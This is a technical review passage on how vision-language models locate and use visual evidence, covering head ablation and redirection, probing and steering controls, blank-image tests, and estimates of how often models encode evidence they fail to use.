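Attention from a head to an object matters only if the object's tokens contain the information the task requires. Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 on photographs that each contain only one object of the type in question. They prompted each model to draw a box around the object and, separately, to list the objects in the picture. The box score averages the shares of boxes that reach an IoU of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which is stricter than the usual threshold of 0.5 alone.

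Like Neo and colleagues, they replaced chosen visual tokens at the input of the backbone with an average token:

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-7B: box | LLaVA-7B: name | InternVL3.5-8B: box | InternVL3.5-8B: name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 58% | 73% | 83% |
| Object | 6% | 19% | 11% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 1% | 11% | 4% | 24% |
| Object without its outermost tokens | 32% | 55% | 72% | 82% |
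| Highest gradient-based scores | 16% | 44% | 16% | 71% |
| Random | 35% | 57% | 70% | 83% |

The last two rows replace as many tokens as the object covers in LLaVA, and slightly more in InternVL. The object's own tokens are clearly the most important for both tasks. More surprisingly, the models did almost as well when only the object's outermost tokens remained (fourth row). For many objects, the edge evidently contains enough information to both name and locate the object.

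In InternVL-3.5, removing the object from only the thumbnail lowered the box score by 36 points, while removing it from only the high-resolution tiles lowered the score by 10. The naming score fell by 10 and 7 points, respectively. The model therefore relies mainly on the low-resolution thumbnail to locate an object.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also enlarged objects by copying random tokens from inside the object into the patches around it, which could put a dog's eye below its mouth. The model's boxes grew by about the right amount, whether the added border was one or two tokens wide. They conclude that the model treats an object as a container, with a box that encloses all the tokens belonging to the object, and that the arrangement of those tokens hardly matters.

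Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested the second part of this claim by shuffling the tokens inside each object. LLaVA-7B's box score stayed at 35.3% and LLaVA-13B's fell from 47.0% to 45.2%, but InternVL3.5-8B's fell from 72.6% to 37.7%. They call the drop slight, which is fair only for LLaVA. InternVL clearly uses the arrangement of an object's parts to draw a box, although its naming score did not change. Its boxes were much more exact than LLaVA's before shuffling, so it may use details at the edges that LLaVA does not.

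### Copying one head at a time

To find out where the models use these tokens, Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked attention to the object from every token after the image, four layers at a time. Performance fell most in the early to middle layers of LLaVA and in the middle to late layers of InternVL. Blocking single layers barely affected naming, which suggests that the models gather information about an object's identity over several layers.

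They then used activation patching to test individual heads. For each of 50 photographs, they made a second version by using an image-editing model to remove the object and fill in the background. They ran the vision-language model on the edited version and replaced one head's output at the prompt positions with its output on the original photograph.

They measured the effect with perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the correct answer. Their mediation fraction has the same form as Γ, the score from the patching experiments on vision encoders:

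MF = (P_base − P_patched) / (P_base − P_source)

P_base is the perplexity without the object, P_source the perplexity with it, and P_patched the perplexity after the replacement. As with Γ, a value near 0 means little effect. A negative value means the head makes the correct answer less likely. The perplexity for boxes excludes brackets and other fixed symbols, which the model predicts easily with or without the object. A question about whether the object was there replaced the naming task, because a list can mention objects in any order.

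Nearly all heads had values close to 0. The exceptions clustered in layers 11–16 in LLaVA and layers 16–22 in InternVL3.5-8B. The LLaVA-7B range, a relative depth of 0.34 to 0.50, includes the layer where probes predict a token's position most accurately and the layer that contains the model's top two localisation heads. The InternVL3.5-8B range overlaps the layers where Park and colleagues found that model's visual retrieval heads. These methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than any one method's result alone.

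The two tasks shared few of their ten highest-scoring heads, only two in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Of their top 50, they shared 20 in LLaVA-7B, 15 in LLaVA-13B and 18 in InternVL, far more than the roughly two expected by chance.

Switching off the heads most important for boxes lowered the box score much more than switching off heads with values near 0. Switching off the heads most important for naming also lowered the box score a lot. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the models first identify an object and then locate it. This is plausible, but some of the heads they removed as naming heads were also box heads, which weakens the argument.

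### Redirecting attention to another region

The experiments so far switch heads off or copy their output. Gandikota and Bau instead changed where heads attend, to see whether the answer would follow. They used comic strips with six panels side by side and asked Qwen3-VL-8B what was happening in each panel in turn. A head's gaze score is its average attention to the panel in question:

Gaze score = (1/6) Σₖ A(k, k)

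A(k, k) is the share of attention that the last prompt token gives to panel k when the question is about panel k. A head that always gives 0.30 to the correct panel scores 0.30, while one that gives 0.30 to the first panel regardless of the question scores 0.30 / 6 = 0.05. A head fixed on a sink therefore ranks low.

The 100 heads with the highest scores, 8.7% of the total, are mostly in layers 20–28 of 36. Gandikota and Bau call them gaze heads. When the model described a whole strip without being asked about single panels, these heads' attention moved from panel to panel along with the text.

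To test the influence of these heads, Gandikota and Bau forced all of the heads' image attention onto one chosen panel. They asked a general question about the strip and used another model to judge which panel the answer described.

| Heads redirected | Answers that describe the chosen panel |
|---|---|
| 5 gaze heads | 36.0% |
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| 200 gaze heads | 73.0% |
| 100 random heads from layers 20–35 | 14.6% |
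| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

Guessing would give 16.7%. With all heads redirected, the model wrote nonsense. The figure for 100 gaze heads depends somewhat on how the question is phrased, and fell to 64.7% with one alternative wording.

Gandikota and Bau could also change the target while the model was writing. The model finished describing one panel and moved to the next target within a few tokens, but it kept numbering its descriptions 1, 2, 3 as if it were reading from left to right. Different heads therefore seem to control the order of the text and the choice of region.

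The same heads work on photographs. Gandikota and Bau directed them to the box around an object and asked the model for the main object "in this part of the image". The model named the right kind of object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for random heads. For small objects, it was right in 61.7% of cases.

Gaze heads and localisation heads are mostly different heads. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the two top-ten lists share one head and the top-100 lists share 26. Redirecting 100 localisation heads gave 60.2%. The localisation criteria select for heads with a compact attention map on each picture, while the gaze score selects for heads whose attention moves to another region when the question changes.

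Gaze heads also lie somewhat deeper than the visual retrieval heads that Park and colleagues found in layers 17–23 of the same model. The studies used different tasks, and a list of 100 heads tends to cover more layers than a list of 20. They also establish different things, because switching a head off shows whether the model needs it, while redirecting it shows whether the head can determine which region the answer describes.

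Redirection worked in all four sizes of Qwen3-VL. It also worked in Ovis1.5, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3.5, with success rates of 63–69%. It worked poorly in LLaVA-1.5-13B (39.0%) and LLaVA-NeXT-7B (35.3%), and failed in Bunny-3B (8.3%). Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads may form only if the vision encoder is trained together with the language model. They present this as a hypothesis because the weaker models also differ in resolution and language backbone.

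The test may also be harder for LLaVA-1.5. Gandikota and Bau had to squash each strip to fit the model's square input, which left each panel only four tokens wide. Kang and colleagues accurately located objects in ordinary photographs using only three of LLaVA-1.5-13B's heads, so the model does have heads that find the region.

A map of where heads attend also leaves out much of the mechanism. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identified heads involved in several steps of producing a description and compared them with Gandikota and Bau's ranking. The ranking's top 100 included 23 of the 32 heads that read from the region being described, but only 3 of the 18 involved in what the paper calls binding, 4 of the 16 that relay information, and none of the 16 that determine the language of the answer. The binding heads and those that work with them are in layers 15–21, while the reading heads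 are in layers 19–34. Some of the processing therefore happens before the layers where most of the attention to the described region appears.

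## Checking that a decoded or attended region is used

Researchers can switch off an attention head to test whether a model needs it, but training a probe involves no such test.

### Why a probe can succeed on information the model ignores

A probe learns any pattern that predicts its labels, whether or not later layers use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on small text-only models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. Probes could still tell past from present in those models' vectors 78–83% of the time, compared with 80–83% for models trained on mixed tenses. Guessing gives 50%.

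Much of this information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. In models that started from random word vectors, probes for tense reached only 60–63%. VLMs also start from pretrained parts, so their vectors probably contain a lot of information that any one task doesn't need.

A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore give the same probe a control task that it can solve only by memorising. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines the probe's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. Measuring selectivity guards against an overly flexible probe, but it would not have caught the problem with tense, because the tense information was in the vectors.

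In a VLM, the label may also be predictable from the question's wording. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) probed models that process images, sound and text, and compared the probes with a classifier that received only the question's text. The text-only classifier scored above 70%, and the probes for vision beat it by only about 3 to 7 percentage points.

### What steering does and does not add

Steering seems to test whether a model uses a decoded or attended region, because researchers change the vectors and check whether the answer changes to match. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed computer-generated objects at each position of a 4 by 4 grid. For each position, they recorded the vector of the object's name in the question and subtracted that vector's average over all 16 positions. They then averaged the results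 over many objects to get a direction for each position, which they call a spatial ID.

They then added these directions to object names in questions about real photographs. Across 11 models, this reversed the preference between "left" and "right" in a median of 64.6% of cases. Random vectors of the same length reversed it in 29.5%, so nearly half of the 64.6% could come from disturbing the model in any direction.

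The remaining effect shows that location directions can change an answer, but not that the model normally uses them. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that infinitely many directions at a layer can have equivalent effects on behaviour. Makelov and colleagues, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), describe a direction made of two parts. One part varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the other can affect the output but is normally dormant. Copying values along the combined direction activates the dormant part, so the experiment produces an effect that does not occur in ordinary use.

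A very large effect can be a warning sign. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare the effect of copying one learned direction from another run with the effect of copying the whole vector at the same place. In a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole vector just before the output moved the answer by one unit, while copying one learned direction moved it by three. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the vector must have pushed the answer back by about two units. They trace most of the excess to training methods that reward a larger effect.

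### Replacing the photograph with a grey image

A steering direction may behave as expected even if it doesn't depend on the image. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, tested this by repeating their measurements with a plain grey image of the same size. They used 1,047 questions from ViewSpatial-Bench about where one object is relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. Each question had two possible answers, in random order.

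In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probes were trained on the vector at the last prompt position, where the model selects its answer. Their accuracy rose sharply at layers 16–24 of 28 (relative depth 0.57–0.86). The table compares the best layer's probe with the model's own answers.

| Question | Number | Probe | Probe with shuffled labels | Answers, real image | Answers, grey image | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
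| Left or right | 518 | 85% | 57% | 82% | 49% | Grounded |
| Above or below | 376 | 94% | 63% | 59% | 60% | Prior |
| In front or behind | 153 | 77% | 55% | 31% | 45% | Inverted |

A "grounded" verdict means accuracy is higher with the real image and falls to chance without it. "Prior" means the image makes no measurable difference, so the answers come from expectations the model already has. "Inverted" means the model scores below chance with the image and moves back towards chance without it, so the image does affect the answers but makes them less accurate.

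The probe scores do not predict whether the model uses the decoded information. Above/below information is the easiest for the probes to decode, yet the model's accuracy on above/below questions doesn't depend on the image at all.

Probes scored only 59–67% on the vectors averaged over the image tokens. Liao and colleagues conclude that the language model assembles the directions at text positions. The causal mask prevents image tokens from encoding which two objects the question compares, so the low scores don't show that these tokens lack the objects' locations.

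### A recovery that works without the image

A probe recovers the above/below answer with 94% accuracy, but the model answers only 59% of these questions correctly, so it appears to encode the answer without using it. To get the model to use this information, Liao and colleagues selected the 64 neurons around layers 20–24 that best distinguished "above" from "below" and amplified their signal by the same strength for every question. Accuracy on above/below questions rose from 59% to 79%, while accuracy on left/right questions barely changed.

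With the grey image, the same edit raised accuracy on above/below questions by 19 points, compared with 21 for the real image, so it had amplified an expectation that did not depend on the picture. According to the appendix, different edit strengths were tried on the evaluation questions, so the 79% may be somewhat high, but this hardly affects the comparison between the two images.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes a stricter test than decoding a property, which is to remove it from the vectors and measure how much the model's performance drops. Removing the above/below direction lowered accuracy from 59% to 50%, while removing a random direction had no effect. The probe had learned a different direction, and removing that one left accuracy at 58%. The model evidently uses the above/below direction, but the direction's content does not come from the image, which a test of use alone would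 not have revealed.

Other steering effects do depend on the image. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about which quarter of a picture contains an object. Steering made the model choose the target answer 16 percentage points more often than a random vector of the same length did. This advantage disappeared on a grey image. In a separate test, the effect was 21 points for left/right and 6 for above/below. The result for quarters may therefore come mostly from the left/right distinction, which would fit Liao and colleagues' conclusions.

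### Using the wrong photograph

A model might respond to a blank image because the input is unusual, rather than because the evidence is missing. Liao and colleagues therefore tried four more replacements, including a photograph from another question of the same type.

They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the two possible answers. This matters for above/below, where "above" is correct in only 31% of questions. They calculate that the model correctly answers 99% of the "above" questions and 40% of the "below" questions. Out of 100 questions, it would get about 31 + 28 = 59 right, but its balanced accuracy would be (99 + 40) / 2 ≈ 70%.

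| Image | Left/right | Above/below | In front/behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 82.6% | 69.8% | 31.6% |
| Grey | 50.7% | 70.3% | 46.3% |
| Black | 49.6% | 70.1% | 44.2% |
| Random noise | 47.4% | 66.5% | 42.7% |
| Real, with patches scrambled | 54.1% | 60.5% | 48.9% |
| Photograph from another question | 50.7% | 68.6% | 45.7% |

The mismatched photograph gives nearly the same results as the grey image, which largely answers the objection about strange inputs. Liao and colleagues say that the results from all five replacements agree, but scrambling the patches lowered above/below accuracy by nine points.

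They describe the prior as a habit of answering "above". A model that always answered "above" would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, but this one reached 70% without the image. The wording must therefore supply some information, most likely through the objects' names. For example, a model could guess from the names alone that a rug is below a table.

For the same reason, a fixed habit cannot explain the probe's 94%. The probe must be using information that varies from question to question, which could come from the objects' names or from the image. Training the same probe on runs with grey images would help separate the two.

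### Why the depth answers are wrong

A score of 31% on a two-way choice is informative, because reversing every answer would give 69%. The model still scored below chance, at 33%, when asked about "closer" and "farther" instead of "front" and "back". Steering towards the correct answer along the depth direction also moved the model's answers the wrong way. Liao and colleagues found this mismatch between the probe's direction and the model's behaviour in seven of eight models.

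In Qwen3-VL-8B, rotating the vectors by about 180 degrees raised depth accuracy from 21% to 77%, about as much as a small trained edit did. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best rotation raised depth accuracy by 16 points, while a trained edit raised it by 43.

The same Qwen2.5-VL-7B can answer depth questions correctly on other benchmarks. On What'sUp, a benchmark of objects on a table, it scored 99.5% on front/behind questions with the matching photographs and 48.5% with mismatched ones. On the 3DSRBench question of which object is closer to the camera, it scored 73% with matching photographs and 49% with mismatched ones.

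Liao and colleagues suggest that the models learned a different convention for "front" and "back" from the one ViewSpatial-Bench uses. If so, "inverted" may describe a disagreement about words or labels more than a failure to see depth. A model that judged depth perfectly but used the opposite convention would score 0%, and its score would rise to chance when it was shown a grey image.

### Fourteen models

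Liao and colleagues repeated the tests on 13 more models. The table gives balanced accuracy with the real image.

| Model | Left/right | Above/below | In front/behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 65.8% | 57.5% | 38.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 86% | 89.5% | 30.9% |
| InternVL3-14B | 88% | 90% | 28.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.5% | – | 52.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.3% | 75.9% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 69.8% | 78.4% | 45.6% |
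| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.7% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.6% | 69.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.7% | 94.6% | 22.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 75.3% | 66.6% | 37.8% |
| Pixtral-12B | 70.8% | 74.5% | 42.2% |
| SpaceOm | 75.6% | 65.3% | 47.3% |
| SpaceQwen-3B | 50.2% | 56.2% | 49.9% |
| SmolVLM-2.2B | 47.4% | 57.4% | 47.8% |

The 14 models use language models from six families, by the paper's count, but three of those families are successive generations of Qwen. Nine of the 14 have a Qwen backbone, so the sample is less varied than six families would suggest.

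The most consistent result is a gap between what probes can decode and how models answer. In every model that Liao and colleagues consider capable, probes decoded above/below with 87–97% accuracy and depth with 73–86%, but the model's answers to questions about these relations were ungrounded or wrong.

They also describe left/right as grounded in every capable model except SmolVLM-2.2B. But Gemma-3-4B and SpaceQwen-3B are also at chance on left/right, so the result holds in 11 of the 14 models.

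The above/below answers depended little on the image in any model, but accuracy varied widely and reached 95% in Qwen3-VL-8B. If that model does almost as well without the image, the wording must nearly determine the answer, and the prior comes partly from the questions. On What'sUp, where the task is to say whether an object is on or under a table, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 99.5% with the right photograph and 47.6% with a mismatched one.

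Depth inversion is the least consistent result. With 153 questions, a score between about 42% and 58% could come from guessing, so only six models are clearly inverted. Liao and colleagues find that the inversion appears as models in a family get larger. The clearest example is Qwen2.5-VL, whose score falls from 48% to 32%. InternVL3 is already inverted at 2 billion parameters and declines further. Gemma-3 falls from 53% to 43% and then rises to 46%, which is weak evidence for any trend.

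### The controls that a claim about a layer needs

Each control addresses a different way in which an apparent finding about a layer can be wrong.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | A probe that can fit any labels | Information from the question's wording, or information the model ignores |
| Blank image | An effect that needs no image | A reaction to an unusual input |
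| Mismatched image | An effect that any photograph would produce | Use of the wrong part of the right photograph |
| Object removed by inpainting | A guess based on the rest of the scene | A reaction to traces of the editing |
| Random heads from the same layers | General damage from switching off heads | Damage from losing any head that attends to the image |
| Off-target layers | An effect that any layer would produce | Small differences between neighbouring layers |

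Inpainting replaces one object with background, so it tests a single region, whereas a blank image tests the whole picture. Schaumlöffel and colleagues kept a photograph only if the model recognised the object before removal and no longer reported it afterwards. Of 6,403 labelled objects, 2,248 passed for all three of their models. This filter excludes objects that a model infers from context, but it also limits their results to easily recognised objects.

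*How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) found that even convincing inpainted fills can change the objects and attributes in a model's caption, as well as the vectors inside the vision encoder. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) adds that an editing model may alter parts of the picture outside the intended area. That study repeated its experiments with a different kind of inpainting model and reached the same main conclusions, which is a sensible check for other studies.

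Random heads are a fair comparison only if they come from the same layers as the selected heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the top 20 visual retrieval heads all lie in six of the 28 layers. If 20 heads were drawn at random from the whole model, only about four would fall in those layers, so a difference between the groups could reflect the layers as much as the heads. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) avoids this by counting the selected heads in each layer and drawing the same number at random from that layer's other heads.

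The choice of off-target layers for comparison also matters. Liao and colleagues' above/below edit did nothing in layers 2–6, which shows that its effect is not general. But the probes found little there for the edit to amplify, so layers just outside the 20–24 band would have been a harder test.

Wang and Xu tested different layers and found that steering the object's name in Qwen2.5-VL-7B worked best at layer 16 on one set of photographs and at layer 8 on another. Testing only one layer can therefore produce a misleading null result. In Janus-Pro-7B, steering strongly affected the next-token scores but did not reduce the accuracy of written answers. Wang and Xu suggest that the model generates its answers through a different pathway. However, they steered at layer 16 when testing written answers, and on the second set of photographs the next-token effect peaked at layer 12 and had almost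 vanished by layer 16.

### Limits of the blank-image test

Whether a model appears to use an image can depend on how the image is removed. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) had SmolVLM choose driving actions from camera frames. When a grey rectangle replaced the road, the model chose the same action as it had with the original frame 90% of the time, but with no image it did so only 10% of the time. A test that only omitted the image would have made the model look highly dependent on the road.

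A model's accuracy without the image also depends on the prompt. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) left the images out of six benchmarks without telling the models. Four leading commercial models of the time kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. Accuracy fell when the researchers instead told the models that the image was missing and asked them to guess. Some of the accuracy that remains without the image comes from ordinary guessing on multiple-choice questions.

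A model can also have the same accuracy with and without the image but give different answers. If adding the image corrected 20 out of 100 answers and made 20 others wrong, accuracy would stay the same even though 40 answers had changed. Counting changed answers, as the driving study does, would detect this.

A "prior" verdict also doesn't show how the model reached its answer. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that some such answers come directly from the wording, while others come from visual content the model has made up internally. A grey image alone would not distinguish the two.

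The main limitation of replacing the image is that it changes the input to every layer at once, so it can show that an answer depends on the image, but not that the dependence arises at layer 16 or layer 24. Knockout is specific to a layer, but *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that it measures the damage from losing a path, and other paths may compensate for that loss. That paper mainly uses activation patching, one layer at a time.

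Kang, Chen and colleagues tested which tokens affect the answer by copying them from a run on a mirrored photograph, in which left and right are reversed, into a run on the original. Copying the image tokens changed the answer most in early layers, while copying all the text tokens changed it most in later layers. Copying only the objects' names had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers. As a control, they changed the photograph's colours instead of mirroring it, but the scores swung between about −20 and 20. This control provides little evidence because the measure divides by the change in the left/right answer, which is close to zero when only the colours change.

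Mirroring an image doesn't change what is in front or behind, so the method cannot show where the depth answers go wrong. Liao and colleagues used steering to investigate this in seven models, and found that its effect on depth peaked in the middle to late layers, at or after the layer where the probe worked best.

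## Three ways grounding fails, and where each appears

An error such as calling a red traffic light green is a representation failure if the image vectors never encoded the colour, and a utilisation failure if they did. The cause of a utilisation failure is sometimes obvious from the prompt. A model that answers "red" to a direct question may still describe a green light if the user writes "Describe the green traffic light", because the text overrides the image.

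A better vision encoder could fix a representation failure, but it would do little for a model that already encodes the colour. Researchers should look for a representation failure in the visual tokens, whereas a failure to use encoded evidence has to occur at the text positions in models that place the image before the question.

### Was the evidence there?

In October 2026, Veikherman and colleagues used a probe called VELens to estimate how common the two failures are. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions about 6,074 photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset in which annotators marked objects and listed attributes each object has or lacks. Each question, such as "What is the color of the car?", came with a list of 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes to choose from. LLaVA got 39.2% of the answers wrong.

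VELens starts from the logit lens. For each visual token inside the object's box, it ranks the whole vocabulary and computes a score:

s = (competing words ranked below the correct word) / (all competing words)

For a colour question, the competing words are the other colours on the list. Suppose that at one patch over a red lamp, "green" ranks 310th in the vocabulary, "red" 450th, "yellow" 900th, "blue" 2,000th and "white" 5,200th. "Red" outranks three of its four competitors, so s is 0.75. The score can detect evidence even when punctuation and function words fill the top of the vocabulary ranking, as they often do.

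Averaging s over the object's tokens gives one number per layer. For a model with L layers, these form a vector S = (S₁, …, S_L), which goes into a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · S + b))

VELens trains one regression for each colour, material or shape, learning the weights w and the constant b from the dataset's labels, not from the model's own answers. If p is at least 0.5, VELens reports evidence for that attribute.

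A second probe tests for evidence of the object. Veikherman and colleagues tried two versions, one using the rank of the object's name at the patches and the other using attention from the object's name in the question to patches inside and outside the box. The combined probe reports evidence only if both the attribute and the object pass. The table gives AUROC on test photographs.

| Probe | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
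|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Material | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Shape | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Object, from word ranks | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Object, from attention | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Attribute, with object from attention | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Ordinary linear classifiers trained on the full vectors did nearly as well on Qwen (0.92, 0.94 and 0.86 for the three attributes), so the result there doesn't depend much on the ranking method.

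The combined probe found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. By this estimate, most of both models' errors are utilisation failures.

### How wrong the estimate could be

The probe makes mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also derive a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence was encoded, a the share in which the probe finds none, and b the share in which it finds none after they add noise to the object. Then

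μ ≥ 1 − a / b

Of 1,000 LLaVA errors, the probe finds no evidence in 156, but more could truly lack it because the probe sometimes reports evidence that isn't there. Correcting for this requires knowing how often the probe finds no evidence when none exists. Nobody can measure that rate directly, so the noisy images serve as a substitute. With 30% noise over the object, the reported bound implies that the probe found no evidence in about 69% of cases.

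If the probe finds nothing at least that often when the evidence is missing, at most 156 / 0.693 ≈ 225 errors can lack the evidence. At least 775 of the 1,000 errors are then utilisation failures, which gives the reported lower bound of 77.5%. For Qwen the bound is 61.0%.

The upper bound uses images in which everything except the object is blurred. The probe found evidence in 88.8% of those, so μ is at most 84.4 / 88.8, or about 95%, which rules out very little. The noise experiment gives a detection rate of 86.5% instead of 84.4% for the same errors on clean images, so the inputs to both bounds are uncertain by about two percentage points.

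The assumption about noise is the weakest part of the argument. The patches of a fire engine photographed at dusk might encode "fire engine" but no colour, and that encoding may still favour "red" because the two go together in text. The probe would then find evidence of a colour that the model never encoded. Noise hides the type of vehicle as well as its colour, so the noisy images would overstate how reliably the probe finds no colour when none is encoded, and the lower bound would be too high. Photographs of objects in unusual colours would test this.

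Some of the errors may also be disagreements about labels. To get short lists of options, Veikherman and colleagues merged many of the dataset's labels, so that beige counts as white, asphalt as stone and octagonal as triangular. A model that calls an octagonal sign "round" is then marked wrong because the correct answer is "triangular". The probe was trained on the same merged labels, so it may well detect evidence for "triangular", and the error then counts as a utilisation failure.

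The probe also doesn't require the correct word to rank first. In the lamp example, "green" outranked "red", but a score of 0.75 might still count as evidence for red. If the patches favour the wrong colour, the error comes at least partly from the representation.

On the other hand, VELens may overcount representation failures because it reads only the tokens inside the object's box. Neo and colleagues found that a good part of the information about an object lies just outside its outline, so some of the information VELens missed may have been in neighbouring tokens. The evidence supports the claim that utilisation failures are common on these questions, but the exact percentages are much less certain than the bounds suggest.

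### Do the usual warnings about probes apply?

A probe can succeed by picking up the wording of the question. That can't happen in the attribute half of VELens, because the visual tokens of both models have no access to the question. The object half measures attention from the object's name in the question, but the name doesn't reveal where the box is. A larger concern is that the object half almost always counts the object as found, at least in LLaVA, so the combined result depends almost entirely on the attribute half.

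Memorisation is also unlikely to explain much. The regression has only one input per layer, and it still worked with a few dozen training examples per value. A version shared across all values detected a colour that Veikherman and colleagues had left out of its training.

VELens is meant to find evidence that a model encodes but doesn't use, so the general warning that a model may not use what a probe can read is no objection here. The timing of the evidence is a problem, though, because VELens combines scores from every layer, including the last few, and by then the text positions have usually finished taking in information from the image. Lin and colleagues could delete the visual tokens of several models about halfway through their layers, or somewhat later, with almost no loss in performance on most benchmarks. If a colour became readable at the patches only after that point, the model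 had little opportunity to use it in that form.

### No single layer, and a partial repair

This concern applies most to Qwen. When Veikherman and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each layer's score, evidence for material was already strong in Qwen's early layers, but evidence for colour and for the object rose sharply only near the end. In LLaVA, evidence for the object increased more gradually. They conclude that no universal layer exists at which visual evidence becomes accessible. Some of the late rise may come from the logit lens, which reads early layers poorly, so information about colour could have been present earlier in a form the lens doesn't read well.

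They then tried to get the models to use the evidence. In every layer and head, they added 2 to the pre-softmax attention scores from the text to the object's tokens, which multiplies the weight on those tokens, relative to all others, by e² ≈ 7.4. The change corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had found evidence and 12% of those in which it had not. It also made 4.7% of previously correct answers wrong.

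The difference between 25.2% and 12% is good evidence that the probe separates two kinds of error. But about three quarters of the supposed utilisation failures remained even when the researchers supplied the object's exact location. In those cases, either low attention to the object was not the problem or the evidence was not really there.

The study covers two models, three attributes and objects with known bounding boxes. Testing how models count objects or relate them to each other would need a different probe, because locating a cat and a dog separately does not show which is on the left.

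### Encoders that do better than the whole model

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion earlier by comparing models with their own vision encoders on six tasks that depend mainly on vision, including judging depth and matching points between images. In a matching question, the model has to say which of four labelled points, A to D, corresponds to a reference point. The full models did much worse than a direct readout of the encoder's vectors, which doesn't involve language, and their performance often fell to near chance.

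*Hidden in plain sight*, by Fu and colleagues, tested three explanations. The first was that visual information degrades as it passes through the model, but probes at every layer were about as accurate as the vision encoder, so the information was still there. The second was that the models had trouble with the prompt. Adding 1, 5 or 10 trained vectors in front of the prompt helped a little, with almost no further gain after the first few.

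The remaining explanation was the language model. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately. Tuning the language model improved accuracy the most and did the most to reduce the models' preference for particular answer options, which resembled the preferences they showed without an image.

The layer probes are the strongest part of this argument because they rule out the simplest kind of representation failure. The fine-tuning result is less decisive. It suggests that the language model is the best place to make a repair, but training may have taught the model a new skill, such as comparing two marked points, rather than getting it to use one it already had. Even so, the gap between probes and answers extends beyond colours and materials, since Liao and colleagues also found it for spatial relations.

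### The right region and the wrong answer

A model might also answer wrongly because it attended to the wrong part of the image. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with VisualCoT, a dataset in which annotators drew boxes around the evidence for each answer. For every layer, they averaged the attention weights over all heads and compared patches inside the boxes with those outside.

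In the deeper layers, patches containing the evidence received much more attention than the others, whether the answer was right or wrong. In one example, the model attended to the correct region but invented a link between "logitech" and "nano receiver", which often occur together in text.

Liu and colleagues ranked layers by how well their attention separated evidence patches from other patches on 100 questions about text in photographs. The table shows the top 10% of layers in each model.

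| Model | Best layers | Relative depth | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14, 15, 17, 19 of 32 | 0.44–0.59 | 0.92 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 13–16 of 40 | 0.33–0.40 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18, 22, 24 of 28 | 0.64–0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 49–53, 55, 56 of 64 | 0.77–0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17, 19, 21, 23 of 34 | 0.50–0.68 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 35, 37, 40, 41, 47, 53, 58 of 62 | 0.56–0.94 | 0.85 |

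Liu and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the evidence but fail to use it. Their attention maps support only the narrower claim that the models often select the right region. A head can attend to small print whose patches are too blurred to read, and the resulting error would be a representation failure. The comparison also averages over many questions, so attention could have missed the evidence in many of the wrong answers.

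They then used the maps to edit the images, darkening the parts that the best layers attend to least, and had the model answer again from the edited image. They tested this method on four sets of questions about text in documents, receipts, infographics and photographs, and scored it by the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Model | Original image | Highlighted image | Source of the attention map |
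|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4 | 78.4 | Same model |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.3 | 75.8 | Same model |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.6 | 61.2 | Same model |
| Gemma-3-27B | 69.3 | 75.3 | Same model |
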